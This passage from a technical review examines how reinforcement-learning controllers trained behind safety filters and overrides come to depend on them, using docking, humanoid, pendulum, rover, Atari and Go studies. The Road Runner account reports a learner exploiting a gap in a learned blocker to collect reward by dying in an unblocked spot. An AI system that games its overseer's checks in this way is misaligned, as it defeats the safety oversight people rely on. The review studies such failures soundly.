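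| Task and override | No penalty, on | No penalty, off | Penalty, on | Penalty, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2D, explicit barrier | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 2D, implicit barrier | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
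| 3D, explicit barrier | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3D, implicit barrier | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In two dimensions, unpenalised controllers trained with three of the four overrides mostly failed without them. Removing the implicit simplex override reduced success from 0.92 to 0.34 for unpenalised controllers and from 0.73 to 0.46 for penalised ones. In three dimensions, penalised controllers trained with the same kind of override did no worse without it, with success of 0.92 compared with 0.89 when it was active.

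The result in the last row has a different cause. The implicit barrier filter intervened on nearly every step and kept almost every craft from docking. Controllers trained with a penalty for violations but no override docked in 80 percent of episodes without the filter and in 3 percent with it.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers trained behind an override sometimes become dependent on it, that this risk is always present, and that a penalty for interventions reduces it. They found that the explicit simplex was the best override to train with. They suggest that its late interventions leave the learner more freedom to explore, whereas a barrier filter's earlier corrections produce more repetitive data. The best training method overall used no override, only a penalty for actual violations, but they recommend an override with an intervention penalty when training itself has to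 be safe.

### What the docking figures can support

Docking success understates how much the controllers relied on the override. The unpenalised controllers trained with the explicit simplex docked almost as often after it was removed, but they broke the speed limit on about two thirds of their steps. The penalised controllers trained the same way broke it on about one step per episode.

The second comparison weakens the case that training with the override caused the failures. In the 2D task with the implicit simplex, controllers trained with neither an override nor a penalty also showed a large gap, docking in 73 percent of episodes with the override and 27 percent without it. Controllers trained with the override did slightly better when it was removed, docking in 34 percent. Hamilton and colleagues state that dependence can arise only from training with an override, but the gap they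 use to detect it also appears without such training.

The controllers that did well without the override, at 93 percent, had trained without one and had lost reward whenever they broke a limit. Training gave the others little incentive to obey the speed limit. Speeding had no consequences for those trained with the override, and it had consequences for those trained without it only if they crashed or left the area.

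The size of the penalty probably matters too. Each intervention incurred a penalty of 0.001, while each step over the maximum speed incurred at least 0.1. In the 2D task with the implicit simplex, the penalised controllers still triggered 108 interventions per episode. Those penalties totalled only about 0.11, so a controller could incur them and still keep most of the reward of 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

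Penalty size might also explain part of the explicit simplex's success. Its unpenalised controllers averaged a return of −22.5 with the override on, although 85 percent of them docked. Only the deduction for speeding is large enough to explain that figure, since 0.1 for each of their 242 interventions comes to about 24. The override therefore seems to have let the craft exceed the speed limit before it acted. If the speeding deduction also applied in penalised training, as the paper's reward function suggests, these learners lost about a hundred times more reward for each correction than learners behind an override that worked perfectly. The implicit simplex also let the craft speed in three dimensions, and there too the penalised controllers kept to the limit without the override.

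Chance had a large effect on success rates. The study includes four batches of ten 2D controllers trained by PPO with neither an override nor a penalty. These batches should differ only by chance, yet their success rates when tested alone were 0.47, 0.37, 0.27 and 0.20. Differences of that size between two training methods are therefore weak evidence. The drop from 0.92 to 0.34 is firmer evidence because both rates come from the same ten controllers.

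Hamilton and colleagues say that whether a controller becomes dependent varies with the seed, citing the larger standard deviations in the affected groups. This argument fails for the success rates, because an outcome that is either 1 or 0 and averages 0.34 always has a standard deviation of 0.47. The standard deviation is the same whether three or four of the ten controllers succeed nearly every time or all ten succeed a third of the time.

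The other experiments provide less evidence about dependence because Soft Actor-Critic never learned to dock reliably with any override. Its best success rate was 11 percent. The researchers note that the reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind. They report that dependence was less common with Soft Actor-Critic, but its success rate was already too low to fall much when the override was removed. Its returns did fall sharply, for example from 0.5 to −49 with the implicit simplex in two dimensions.

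On the pendulum, PPO controllers trained on the actions they proposed balanced almost perfectly with or without the override. The listed discount factor for these runs is 0, which means training counted only the immediate reward. It therefore ignored delayed failures, where an override matters most. Only the PPO controllers trained on executed actions depended on the override, keeping the pendulum up for all 200 steps with it and for an average of 65 without it. Training on executed actions is a poor match for PPO because it is an on-policy algorithm.

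### Ending the episode at the first intervention

One way to prepare a learner to run without the override is to train it as if every intervention ended the episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) does this with a method called SAILR. When the override rejects a proposed action, a backup policy takes over and brings the real system to safety. In the learner's training data, however, the rejected action earns a reward of −1 and the episode ends there, with no further reward.

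This removes the tie between safe and unsafe proposals. Suppose driving at 3 earns 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Proposing 3 forever is worth 10, while proposing 8 is worth −1, even though the filter would have replaced the 8 with a safe 3.

SAILR uses estimated risk to determine when to intervene. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated probability of eventual failure if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the backup policy, with early failures counting for more. The override acts when this estimate is higher for the proposed action than for the backup's action by more than a threshold $\eta$. Because the rule compares the two risks, the override stays inactive where the backup could not help.

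The guarantee covers the finished policy running alone. Let $F(\hat\pi)$ be its probability of failure, again with early failures weighted more heavily. If its return in the modified problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then

$$F(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \bar Q_0 + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\bar Q_0$ is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the starting state, and $\sigma$ allows for a risk estimate that is too optimistic. So the policy is nearly as safe as the backup if the learning and the risk estimate are good enough.

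The proof relies on the fact that a controller behaves the same with and without the override until the first intervention. Removing the override can therefore cause extra failures only in episodes where it would have acted. The optimal policy in the modified problem never triggers the override, and a near-optimal one can trigger it only rarely, because each intervention carries a penalty of at least 1.

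The guarantee's conditions are strict. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. For $\varepsilon$ to add at most one percentage point to the failure probability, the learned policy must come within 0.01 of the best return, or one part in 10,000. The threshold and the estimation error together must also stay below 0.0001 to add at most another point. A larger penalty relaxes the first requirement. For example, a penalty of 100 would allow an $\varepsilon$ of 1.

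The controller loses performance where a good policy would have triggered the override. Wagener and colleagues show that this loss is at most the chance that the comparison policy triggers an intervention, multiplied by the sum of the penalty's size and $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 increases that multiplier from 101 to 200.

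The guarantee also requires that, in every state where the override would reject some action, at least one other action passes. A rule that looks only one step ahead can break this condition. For example, a car might earn a reward of 1 per step for racing towards a wall. After ten steps it can no longer stop, so the rule rejects every action and the episode ends with a reward of −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, racing is worth about 6.2, while driving carefully forever at 0.5 per step is worth only 5. The learner will therefore choose to race, and without the override it will crash.

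Something similar seems to have happened when Wagener and colleagues trained a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. One override predicted the height after the proposed action and reset the robot if that height was close to the limit. No violations occurred in training, but the finished controllers were consistently unsafe without the override. The researchers think this override probably left some states without a permitted action. Overrides that planned several steps ahead produced controllers that were consistently safe once the override was removed. Their returns were comparable to those of Constrained Policy Optimization, with far fewer violations during training.

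### Filtering and penalising for a robot without a filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested the same question more recently in *CBF-RL*. They wanted a walking robot that needs no filter after training, because humanoids have little computing time to spare and only noisy estimates of their own state. Their method filters every training action through a barrier condition and reduces the reward when a proposed action breaks it. In tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, robots trained with this method avoided crowded crossings.

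The deduction has two parts, one for how far the proposed action breaks the condition and one for how far it is from the filtered action. Both are zero if the filter would have passed the proposal. The barrier filter described earlier, for example, caps the approach speed at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. With the paper's settings for its simplest task, proposing 1.5 metres per second at that distance leads to a deduction of about 198, while a step at full speed straight towards the goal earns 20.

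In the simplest task, a point-like robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained four versions and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
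| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

This is clearer evidence than the docking study provides that an override can do harm. The controller trained with only a filter did worse on its own than the one trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. One would expect this if the unfiltered controller had learned from its collisions, which lowered its reward, while the filtered one had never collided. However, the results don't include the spread across training runs, and the docking study shows how much luck can matter.

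The penalty accounted for nearly all of the controller's safety once the filter was removed. Training with the filter as well as the penalty raised unassisted success by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within the error expected from 1,000 tests. When the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, the difference grew to about four points (91.7 versus 87.6 percent). The filter mainly helped by preventing violations during training, and it also sped up learning.

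On hardware, a Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles without a filter, even when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, where a version trained without the method caught its feet and stumbled. The paper reports no failure rate for these demonstrations. Its theory covers the filtered motion in simulation and provides no guarantee like SAILR's for the policy alone.

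The stair climbing raises a further difficulty because the robot did not see the stairs. In simulation, the filter had access to the position of the next step, but the real robot could sense only its own joints and movement. An override can replace a controller's actions with ones based on information the controller will never have, and training cannot always make up for that.

Suppose the safe speed is 3 on a dry road and 1 on a wet one, each half of the time, and only the filter can tell them apart. If the reward is speed minus a penalty of $w$ per unit of correction, always proposing 3 earns an average of $2 - w$, and always proposing 1 earns 1. If $w$ is below 1, the learner proposes 3 and will crash on wet roads once the filter is removed. If $w$ is above 1, it proposes 1 and drives slowly on dry roads even with the filter in place. No value of $w$ produces a controller that is both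 fast on dry roads and safe on wet ones without the filter. The humanoid had an advantage over this learner because it could feel a stair with its feet and adjust.

### Whether dependence matters if the filter stays

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that a controller trained with a filter may perform badly without it, but say this is not a problem if the filter stays in use. They focus on how well the controller and filter work together, while other researchers try to phase the filter out during training. Oh and colleagues likewise advise engineers to deploy a policy with the filter it was trained with, as their optimality theorem requires.

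The opposing view starts from cases where the override cannot stay in place. Wagener and colleagues point out that an override may depend on resources available only in training, such as heavy planning computations. Yang and colleagues are concerned with the humanoid's limits. Even a permanent override can be unavailable at times, as the F-16 system is.

Between these cases lies a filter that is always on but occasionally makes a mistake. Dependence then affects how often the mistakes matter. If the filter misses 1 unsafe proposal in 10,000 and its misses are independent of the proposals, the rate of unsafe actions is the product of two rates:

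$$\text{unsafe actions per step} = \text{unsafe proposals per step} \times \text{share missed}.$$

A policy that proposes an unsafe action every 10 steps gets one past the filter every 100,000 steps, while a policy that proposes one every 1,000 steps gets one past every 10 million. At the humanoid controller's 50 steps a second, an unsafe action would get through about every 33 minutes with the first policy and every 56 hours with the second. The two policies could perform identically in a short test with the filter on.

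The assumption of independence is hard to justify if the policy and the filter use the same sensors. Suppose that half of the careful policy's unsafe proposals come when a sensor has failed, and that the filter misses 1 in 10 of those. Unsafe actions then occur about once in 20,000 steps, which is more often than the first calculation gave for the policy that makes a hundred times as many unsafe proposals. Engineers therefore need to know when the filter fails as well as how often.

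If the filter stops working altogether, safety depends only on how often the policy itself proposes unsafe actions. At 50 steps a second, the dependent controller proposes its first unsafe action after about a fifth of a second on average, and the careful one after about 20 seconds. The longer interval could give a person or another backup system time to stop the robot.

Training a controller to work without the filter need not make it worse while the filter is present. In the navigation test of Yang and colleagues, success with the filter on stayed at 99 percent when the penalty was added. Performance can suffer more if the filter is too cautious, because a penalised policy also learns the filter's needless limits. Keeping the filter still clearly helped the controller trained to work without one, which failed in 1.0 percent of runs with the filter and 7.3 percent without it.

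## What the learner comes to treat as safe

A controller that has to stay safe without its filter must have learned which actions are dangerous, but a working filter keeps most of that information out of the training data. The data lacks failures, the recorded values include the effects of the filter's interventions, and the learner picks up the filter's mistakes. The learner can also forget what it once learned about danger.

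### Blocked actions and the critic's guesses

In ordinary reinforcement learning, acting on an overestimate tends to correct it. If the critic's value for a speed of 8 is too high, the policy chooses that speed, the vehicle crashes and the value drops. The speed filter keeps the vehicle from driving at 8, so a critic trained on executed speeds can continue to overestimate that speed's value.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, measured how much these missing records can matter. They trained controllers to balance a pendulum on a cart, with a backup controller standing by. They call an action unrecoverable if it leaves the backup unable to guarantee safety. In one training method, the override replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one, the learner stored the replacement, and the episode continued. In the other, as in SAILR, the learner stored the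 blocked action with a poor reward, and the episode ended. After a million training steps, the researchers tested each controller without an override from 1,000 starting states and stopped each test at the first unrecoverable action.

| Algorithm | What the learner stored for a blocked action | Tests with an unrecoverable action | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (on-policy) | the backup's action | 1,000 | 113 |
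| TRPO | a random safe action | 1,000 | 183 |
| TRPO | the blocked action, penalised | 0 | 4,604 |
| DDPG (off-policy) | the backup's action | 1,000 | 62 |
| DDPG | a random safe action | 1,000 | 6 |
| DDPG | the blocked action, penalised | 0 | 4,596 |

The TRPO rows are weak evidence about the effect of leaving failures out of the training data, because TRPO learns on-policy and storing executed actions already suits it badly. DDPG can learn from such actions, so its own failures are stronger evidence of that effect. In the penalised runs, the learner probably learned to avoid unrecoverable actions largely because they ended the episode. The paper's appendix gives such an action a reward of 0 and a good step nearly 10, so the learner mainly loses the reward it would have collected afterwards.

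The gap between 1,000 and 0 also makes the filtered controllers look worse than they were. Those trained on the backup's actions lasted about 15 steps on average, or roughly one unsafe proposal in 15. A controller with that error rate can perform well with its override on, but it has practically no chance of lasting 500 steps without it.

The same gap can affect a filter that relies on its own critic. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) worked with a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. No one could write down a formula for spilling, so they trained the filter from camera images that people had labelled as safe or failed. The filter's safety critic learned from the actions of a fallback policy whose only aim was to avoid spills. In use, the critic had to evaluate actions that the task controller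 took but the fallback policy rarely did, such as dragging the bag along the table.

The fix was to fill half of the critic's training data with the task controller's behaviour. In one test, the arm followed a scripted diagonal lift that always spilled the sweets if nothing intervened. When the critic was trained only on the fallback policy's data, the filter made the arm move erratically and spill the sweets in 20 percent of trials. Training the critic on the mixed data led to fewer spills. The paper plots only ten runs for each method, so the 20 percent is rough.

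A hand-written filter avoids this weakness because it uses a model to calculate whether an action is safe instead of generalising from examples. The task critic trained behind it still has the weakness, since it too learns mostly from actions that a cautious routine has approved.

### Values that include the rescue

A learner that stores its proposals has data on 8, but those data are valid only while the filter is on. The learner can also give states misleading values in this way, even if it has explored everything and its critic is exact.

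Suppose a robot can walk along a narrow ledge for a reward of 1 per step or across open ground for 0.9. On the ledge, the policy proposes a step over the edge one time in ten, and the filter always replaces it with a safe step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ledge is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and the open ground is worth 9, so the learner prefers the ledge. Without the filter, a fall costs 100 and ends the episode. The value of the ledge then satisfies

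$$V = 0.9\,(1 + 0.9\,V) + 0.1 \times (-100),$$

which gives about −48. The value of 10 was accurate, but it described the policy and the filter together. More training behind the same filter will not change it.

Storing executed actions does not solve this problem. A critic trained on them still estimates returns with the override acting from the next step onwards, so it also values the ledge at 10. A correction penalty helps because it subtracts reward for each rescue. Here any penalty above 1 makes the open ground the better choice. That threshold depends only on the difference in reward between the two routes and how often the policy slips, so it would be the same whether a fall reduced the reward by 100 or by a million.

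For a safety filter's own critic, including the rescue is deliberate. Nakamura and colleagues start from a safety value that, with the margin $g$ used earlier, has the form

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state. This is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it takes the best possible action from now on. A car 8 units from a wall at a speed of 3.9 has a positive value, because braking at full strength will just stop it in time. A filter can use that number because the filter will brake. A task controller that used the same number to decide when to worry could wait one step too long and crash.

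The rescue can also enter a safety critic's data unintentionally. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic for a simulated four-legged robot. The critic predicts whether the robot will get through the next $H$ steps without a failure that ends the episode, and a filter uses the prediction to correct the robot's actions. The labels come from outcomes recorded during training with the filter running, so when the filter saves the robot from a fall, the state before the rescue is labeled "safe".

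A learned filter that works well could therefore weaken itself. The more falls it prevents, the safer the states near a fall appear in new data, and the less likely its critic is to trigger a correction there. Falls would then return and supply unsafe labels again. A hand-written filter avoids this cycle because its boundary does not depend on the data, but a task critic trained with that filter active still learns to treat states near the boundary as harmless.

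To measure this effect directly, researchers would compare a critic's estimates with the returns the controller earns without the override. The docking experiments of Hamilton and colleagues come close, since many of their controllers did well with the override and badly without it. But they recorded returns and docking success, not the critic's estimates, so inflated values are only one possible explanation for the difference.

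### Mistakes in what the filter blocks and passes

If a filter blocks harmless actions, a learner penalised for blocked proposals learns to avoid those actions too. If the filter passes a harmful action, the effect depends on whether the reward counts the harm. Suppose a faulty speed filter allows a proposed speed of 9, which leads to a crash. If the reward subtracts 100 for the crash, the learner finds out that 9 is bad. But engineers who trust the filter to prevent crashes may leave them out of the reward. Driving at 9 then earns a reward of 9, and the learner settles on a speed the filter should have blocked.

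This happened in an early study of Atari games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a learner play for about four and a half hours and block every action that would have led to a "catastrophe", a game event they had ruled out in advance. They penalized the learner for each blocked action and substituted a safe one. They then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

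| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | no catastrophes, and the learner mastered the game |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | no catastrophes, with impressive scores |
| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Learners without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

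Road Runner was difficult because a player could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where points were easier to collect than on the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for most of the training. After 16 million frames, the learner learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The death rate then rose almost to the level of a learner with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because that position looked unlike its training examples.

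The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to the 0.0001 in the table. A few bad labels had made a large difference because the learner kept returning to whatever the Blocker missed.

The researchers also had to keep the Blocker from stopping too many harmless actions. It gives each action a score and blocks those above a threshold. A very low threshold stops nearly every catastrophe but blocks too much else, so they suggest starting low and raising it until the learner can make progress in the game. In Pong, where the forbidden zone was easy to recognise, the finished Blocker stopped every catastrophe by several other learners while still letting them master the game. One of these learners had previously earned rewards for entering the zone.

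The Blocker was a neural network, but it did not change while it oversaw the learner, so a gap in a hand-written rule would be just as easy to find by chance and just as rewarding to use. The gaps have different causes, since a classifier fails on unfamiliar images and a hand-written rule fails where its author overlooked a case or used a wrong model. A verified filter has no gaps as long as its model holds, which is a strong reason to use one where such a model exists. Saunders and colleagues doubted that anyone could hand-code a rule for complex settings with many kinds of accident.

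In more recent work, the overseer keeps learning. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an agent that learns when to take over from a robot's policy, what to do instead and when to hand control back, while the policy is still training and a person stands by as a backup. Such an agent can close gaps as they appear, but its mistakes also change over time.

### Lessons about danger that fade

A neural network uses the same parameters for every situation, so an update that improves play in one state can change behaviour in another. Normally the damage shows up when the learner revisits the second state. But a learner trained to avoid danger seldom revisits dangerous states, so what it learned about them can drift without being tested.

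Saunders and colleagues observed this in Pong. For comparison with the Blocker, they let a learner continue without blocking but with a penalty for catastrophes so large that no game could make up for it. The learner soon avoided most catastrophes but kept causing some. To find out why, they counted how often the blocked learner, which had mastered the game, still attempted a forbidden move. They varied whether it was still learning and whether it chose its actions with some randomness.

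| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice according to the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while learning continued, but switching off learning reduced the attempts in both rows. The researchers conclude that the learner kept forgetting. In its normal form, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3, long after it had mastered the game. Freezing a controller is therefore only safe if engineers do it when that probability is low, because a snapshot taken at 0.3 would make the mistake permanent.

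An override with a penalty makes forgetting less harmful. If the learner forgets to avoid a forbidden action and tries it, the override blocks the action and the penalty retrains the learner to avoid it. The unblocked learner had to cause a real catastrophe each time it relearned this. An override without a penalty also prevents the damage, but it doesn't remind the learner to avoid the action.

Replay buffers delay the problem for off-policy learners. Suppose a buffer holds a million tuples and an untrained policy makes one unsafe proposal in 100. The buffer then contains about 10,000 unsafe proposals, and a batch of 256 tuples includes two or three. Once the policy improves to one in 100,000 and the old tuples have dropped out, the buffer contains about ten, and only one batch in roughly 390 includes any. Ju and colleagues describe the same drift in safety critics, which get fewer and fewer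 examples of failure as the robot improves and can lose their ability to detect it.

### Recording what the blocked action would have done

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues uses simulation to supply the missing records. When the override rejects a proposal, the backup controls the real machine while a model calculates what the proposal would have done over one time step. The learner stores the proposal with this simulated outcome. While the backup is in control, the learner's policy keeps making proposals, and the system simulates each one. The learner regains control once the override determines that the switch is safe.

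In the speed example, the simulated record for a proposed 8 is $(s, 8, -100, \text{crash})$. This record is only as accurate as the model, and the table shows this for three models.

| Model | Limit the filter enforces | Record for a proposed 8 | Record for a proposed 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: crashes start above 3 | 3 | reward −100, crash | reward 2.5, really driven |
| Too lenient: crashes start above 9, but the filter has its own correct limit | 3 | reward 8, no crash | reward 2.5, really driven |
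| Too strict: crashes start above 2, and the filter uses the same model | 2 | reward −100, crash | reward −100, crash |

With the lenient model, the learner comes to prefer speeds of 8 and even 9. The filter stops it every time, and each stop adds another false record in favour of speeding. If the filter used the same lenient model, it would let 8 through and the vehicle would crash. With the strict model, the learner stays at 2, because its records show 2.5 as a disaster.

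Phan and colleagues avoid the false reward in the second row by giving every rejected action a fixed penalty, whatever the simulation predicts. The third row still applies, because a harmless action that the filter rejects gets the same penalty as a deadly one. Simulated records of actions that pass the check also depend on the model, and the researchers leave differences between the model and the real system to future work.

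Their main test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. They first trained its controller for 5 million steps, then ran it with the override from 10,000 starting positions. The backup took over in 456 of these runs and was in control for about 71,000 steps, with one training update for each. Tested without the override from 1,000 positions, the original controller proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After the extra training, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. With three million further samples of ordinary training instead, it still proposed one in 78 runs and reached the target in only 879. The researchers attribute the difference to where the samples came from, since the override acts near obstacles and ordinary training starts from random positions.

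A second experiment controlled insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. The controller cannot undo an overdose, so the backup can only switch off the pump. The researchers deliberately stopped the initial training early, and the resulting controller proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 tests. After retraining, it did so in none, and its average return almost tripled. They note that a controller may perform badly in practice because its training model did not match the patient. In that case, a simulation with the same model would also produce misleading records.

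Simulation may not always be worth the effort. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied the same design to a neural network that regulates the voltage from solar panels in a small power grid. They compared two ways of collecting training data while the backup is in control. One stored the backup's actions and their observed results, and the other simulated the network's proposed actions. They reported similar benefits from both and preferred the first, which needs no model.

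Training on the backup's actions failed completely in the pendulum experiments. The power-grid results may differ because the learner there also stored the rejected action that triggered the switch, with a reward of −1,000, and kept its data from earlier training. Both versions therefore contained records of dangerous proposals. The comparison suggests that one penalised record per intervention may be enough, and that simulating every later step adds little.

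Damare and colleagues also checked their model against a more detailed, industry-standard simulator. With only the solar panels connected to the main grid, the two voltages differed by 0.04 percent on average and 0.08 percent at most. The override in that set-up switched to the backup when the voltage was still 0.46 percent below the safety limit, about three time steps before a violation, so the model error was small compared with the margin. However, they measured the error while the cautious backup was in control, and it may be larger for the reckless actions that a simulated record has to describe.

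How much extra work simulation takes also depends on the override. Hamilton and colleagues point out that an override that already simulates each proposal to check its safety can reuse the result as the estimated outcome. A barrier filter or a hand-written rule may need a separate model, which gives the learner two descriptions of danger that can conflict.

### Keeping failures, or having them only in simulation

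Ju and colleagues store safe transitions in one buffer and transitions that led to a failure in another. Every training batch draws a fixed share from each, so the critic keeps training on falls however rare they become.

A fixed share also makes failures look more common than they are. Suppose that 1 percent of real transitions lead to a failure but half of each batch does. Relative to safe examples, failures then count 99 times as much as they should. A state with a true failure risk of 1 percent will get an estimate of

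$$\frac{0.01 \times 99}{0.01 \times 99 + 0.99} = 0.5,$$

and a filter that acts on this estimate will intervene far too often. Engineers can correct for the known ratio or adjust the threshold, but they have to do so deliberately. Old failures can also go out of date if the robot gets better brakes or a new motor.

In simulation, Ju and colleagues' robot handled disturbances better than a robot with no filter and one with an existing type of learned barrier filter. Their main experiments did not vary the buffers, so it is unknown how much the stored failures contributed. They did vary the critic's time horizon, and 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and became overcautious in conditions that differed from training.

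They also train several critics and treat disagreement among them as a sign that data are missing. The filter uses this disagreement in two ways that pull in opposite directions. It relies on the more pessimistic critics, which makes it intervene sooner, but it also shrinks each correction as the disagreement grows. For an action $u^0$ that fails the safety condition $a^\top u \ge c$, the corrected action is

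$$u = u^0 + \frac{c - a^\top u^0}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\,a,$$

where $\sigma$ measures the disagreement and $\lambda$ is the price of leaving the condition unmet. If $\lVert a\rVert^2$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, a disagreement of 1 halves the correction. The filter is therefore least forceful where its critics know least. A filter based on a verified model does not have to make this compromise.

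Engineers can also write failures into the training signal directly. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, trained a filter whose episodes end as soon as the system fails, so its critic never collects data from inside the unsafe region. They add a loss term that pulls the critic's value for unsafe states towards

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma},$$

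where $T$ is the maximum length of an episode. With a discount factor of 0.9 and long episodes, this is about −10.

The term covers failures but not the states from which failure is unavoidable. The critic has to learn about those from episodes that end in failure. In theory, a value of 0 separates them from the safe states. Because a trained critic is never exact, Sue and colleagues raise the threshold above 0, which makes the filter more cautious. A hand-written filter could help a task learner more here, since its safe set already excludes the states that lead inevitably to failure. An engineer could give every state outside that set a low value without the machine going near any of them, but any error in the set's boundary would carry over to those values.

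The remaining option is to let the learner fail where failure is harmless. Nakamura and colleagues train their safety critic inside a learned model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show, so the critic can learn from as many simulated spills of sweets as it needs. The model itself still has to be trained on real recordings, and people have to label the spills in them. The method also assumes that the task controller is finished. If the controller were still learning, the half of the data that represents its behaviour would become out of date.

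Some dangers are hard to simulate. Saunders and colleagues argue that in many tasks no one can accurately simulate how people respond to an AI system, and that safety matters most in these tasks. Even after good lessons in simulation, a learner can forget them as it continues training on the real machine behind a filter, unless it keeps replaying them. Phan and colleagues found that retraining was more stable when they started with the data stored from the initial training and let new samples gradually replace it.

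## Hand-written modules in game-playing systems

Developers of game programs rarely need a safety filter during training, because a lost game harms no one. They write expert code because some parts of a game are easy to program but hard for a network to learn. This code can affect the training signal without replacing the network's move, so only some of it counts as an override.

### How self-play feeds on itself

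Most strong Go programs, and many chess programs, learn by playing against copies of themselves, in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. A network has two outputs, a policy that gives each move a probability and a value that predicts the result of the game. Before each move, a tree search uses the policy to guide which continuations it tries and the value to judge the positions it reaches. Each continuation it tries is called a visit, and more visits generally mean stronger play.

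Suppose the policy gives three moves the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search finds a strong reply to the first move, so it spends only 20 of its 100 visits there, 70 on the second move and 10 on the third. The visit shares 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 become the policy's new target. When the game ends, its result $z$ (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) becomes the target for the value $v$ of every position in the game. Training then reduces the loss

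$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a,$$

where $q_a$ is the share of visits that move $a$ received and $p_a$ is the policy's probability for it. The improved network guides the next search, which produces better targets.

Errors also feed back through this loop, because code that changes $q_a$ or $z$ changes the network, which then plays the games that supply the next targets. The learner is also its own opponent here, whereas in robot training the laws of physics stay the same however badly the learner performs.

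### Ladder results as an input

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A ladder is a series of moves that each threaten to capture the group on the next turn. It can run across the whole board, and a short routine can follow it to the end, but networks often get its outcome wrong. Cazenave's *Combining tactical search and deep learning in the game of Go* reports that AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, receives the results of ladder searches as part of its input.

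The ladder routine adds a fact about the position instead of overriding the network, and the network learns from its games how much that fact matters. The same arrangement would solve the earlier wet-road problem, in which only the filter could detect whether the road was wet. A learner that received the filter's reading as an input could drive fast on dry roads and slowly on wet ones. The drawback is that the network will always need the routine, because without it the network would lack an input it trained with.

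Cazenave's own program, Golois, uses ladders differently. Its network learned to predict the moves of strong human players, but the program lost games by overlooking obvious ladders. Cazenave added a rule that raises the network's score for a move that captures or saves more than four stones in a ladder, and lowers it for a move that extends a ladder that will lose more than four. The score changes by the number of stones captured, saved or lost.

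The Golois rule overrides the network only during play, so it doesn't affect what the network learns. Cazenave says that the rule occasionally wastes a move, because the ladder isn't always the most important thing on the board, but that it often saves a game. He doesn't compare win rates with and without the rule. He planned to give the network the results of more complex tactical searches as inputs, which would let it learn the exceptions that his rule ignores.

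### Corrected results as labels

Chess programmers have computed tables that list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained by self-play, use a tool called the rescorer to correct their training data with these tables. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously*, written by a developer, explains that the rescorer looks up the positions of a finished game, sets the correct result and number of remaining moves where the tables determine them, and passes this information back to earlier positions.

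Suppose White has a king and rook against a lone king, which is a winning endgame, but carelessly lets Black capture the rook. The game ends in a draw.

| Position | Recorded result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| Move 40, too many pieces for the tables | draw | win for White |
| Move 60, king and rook against king | draw | win for White |
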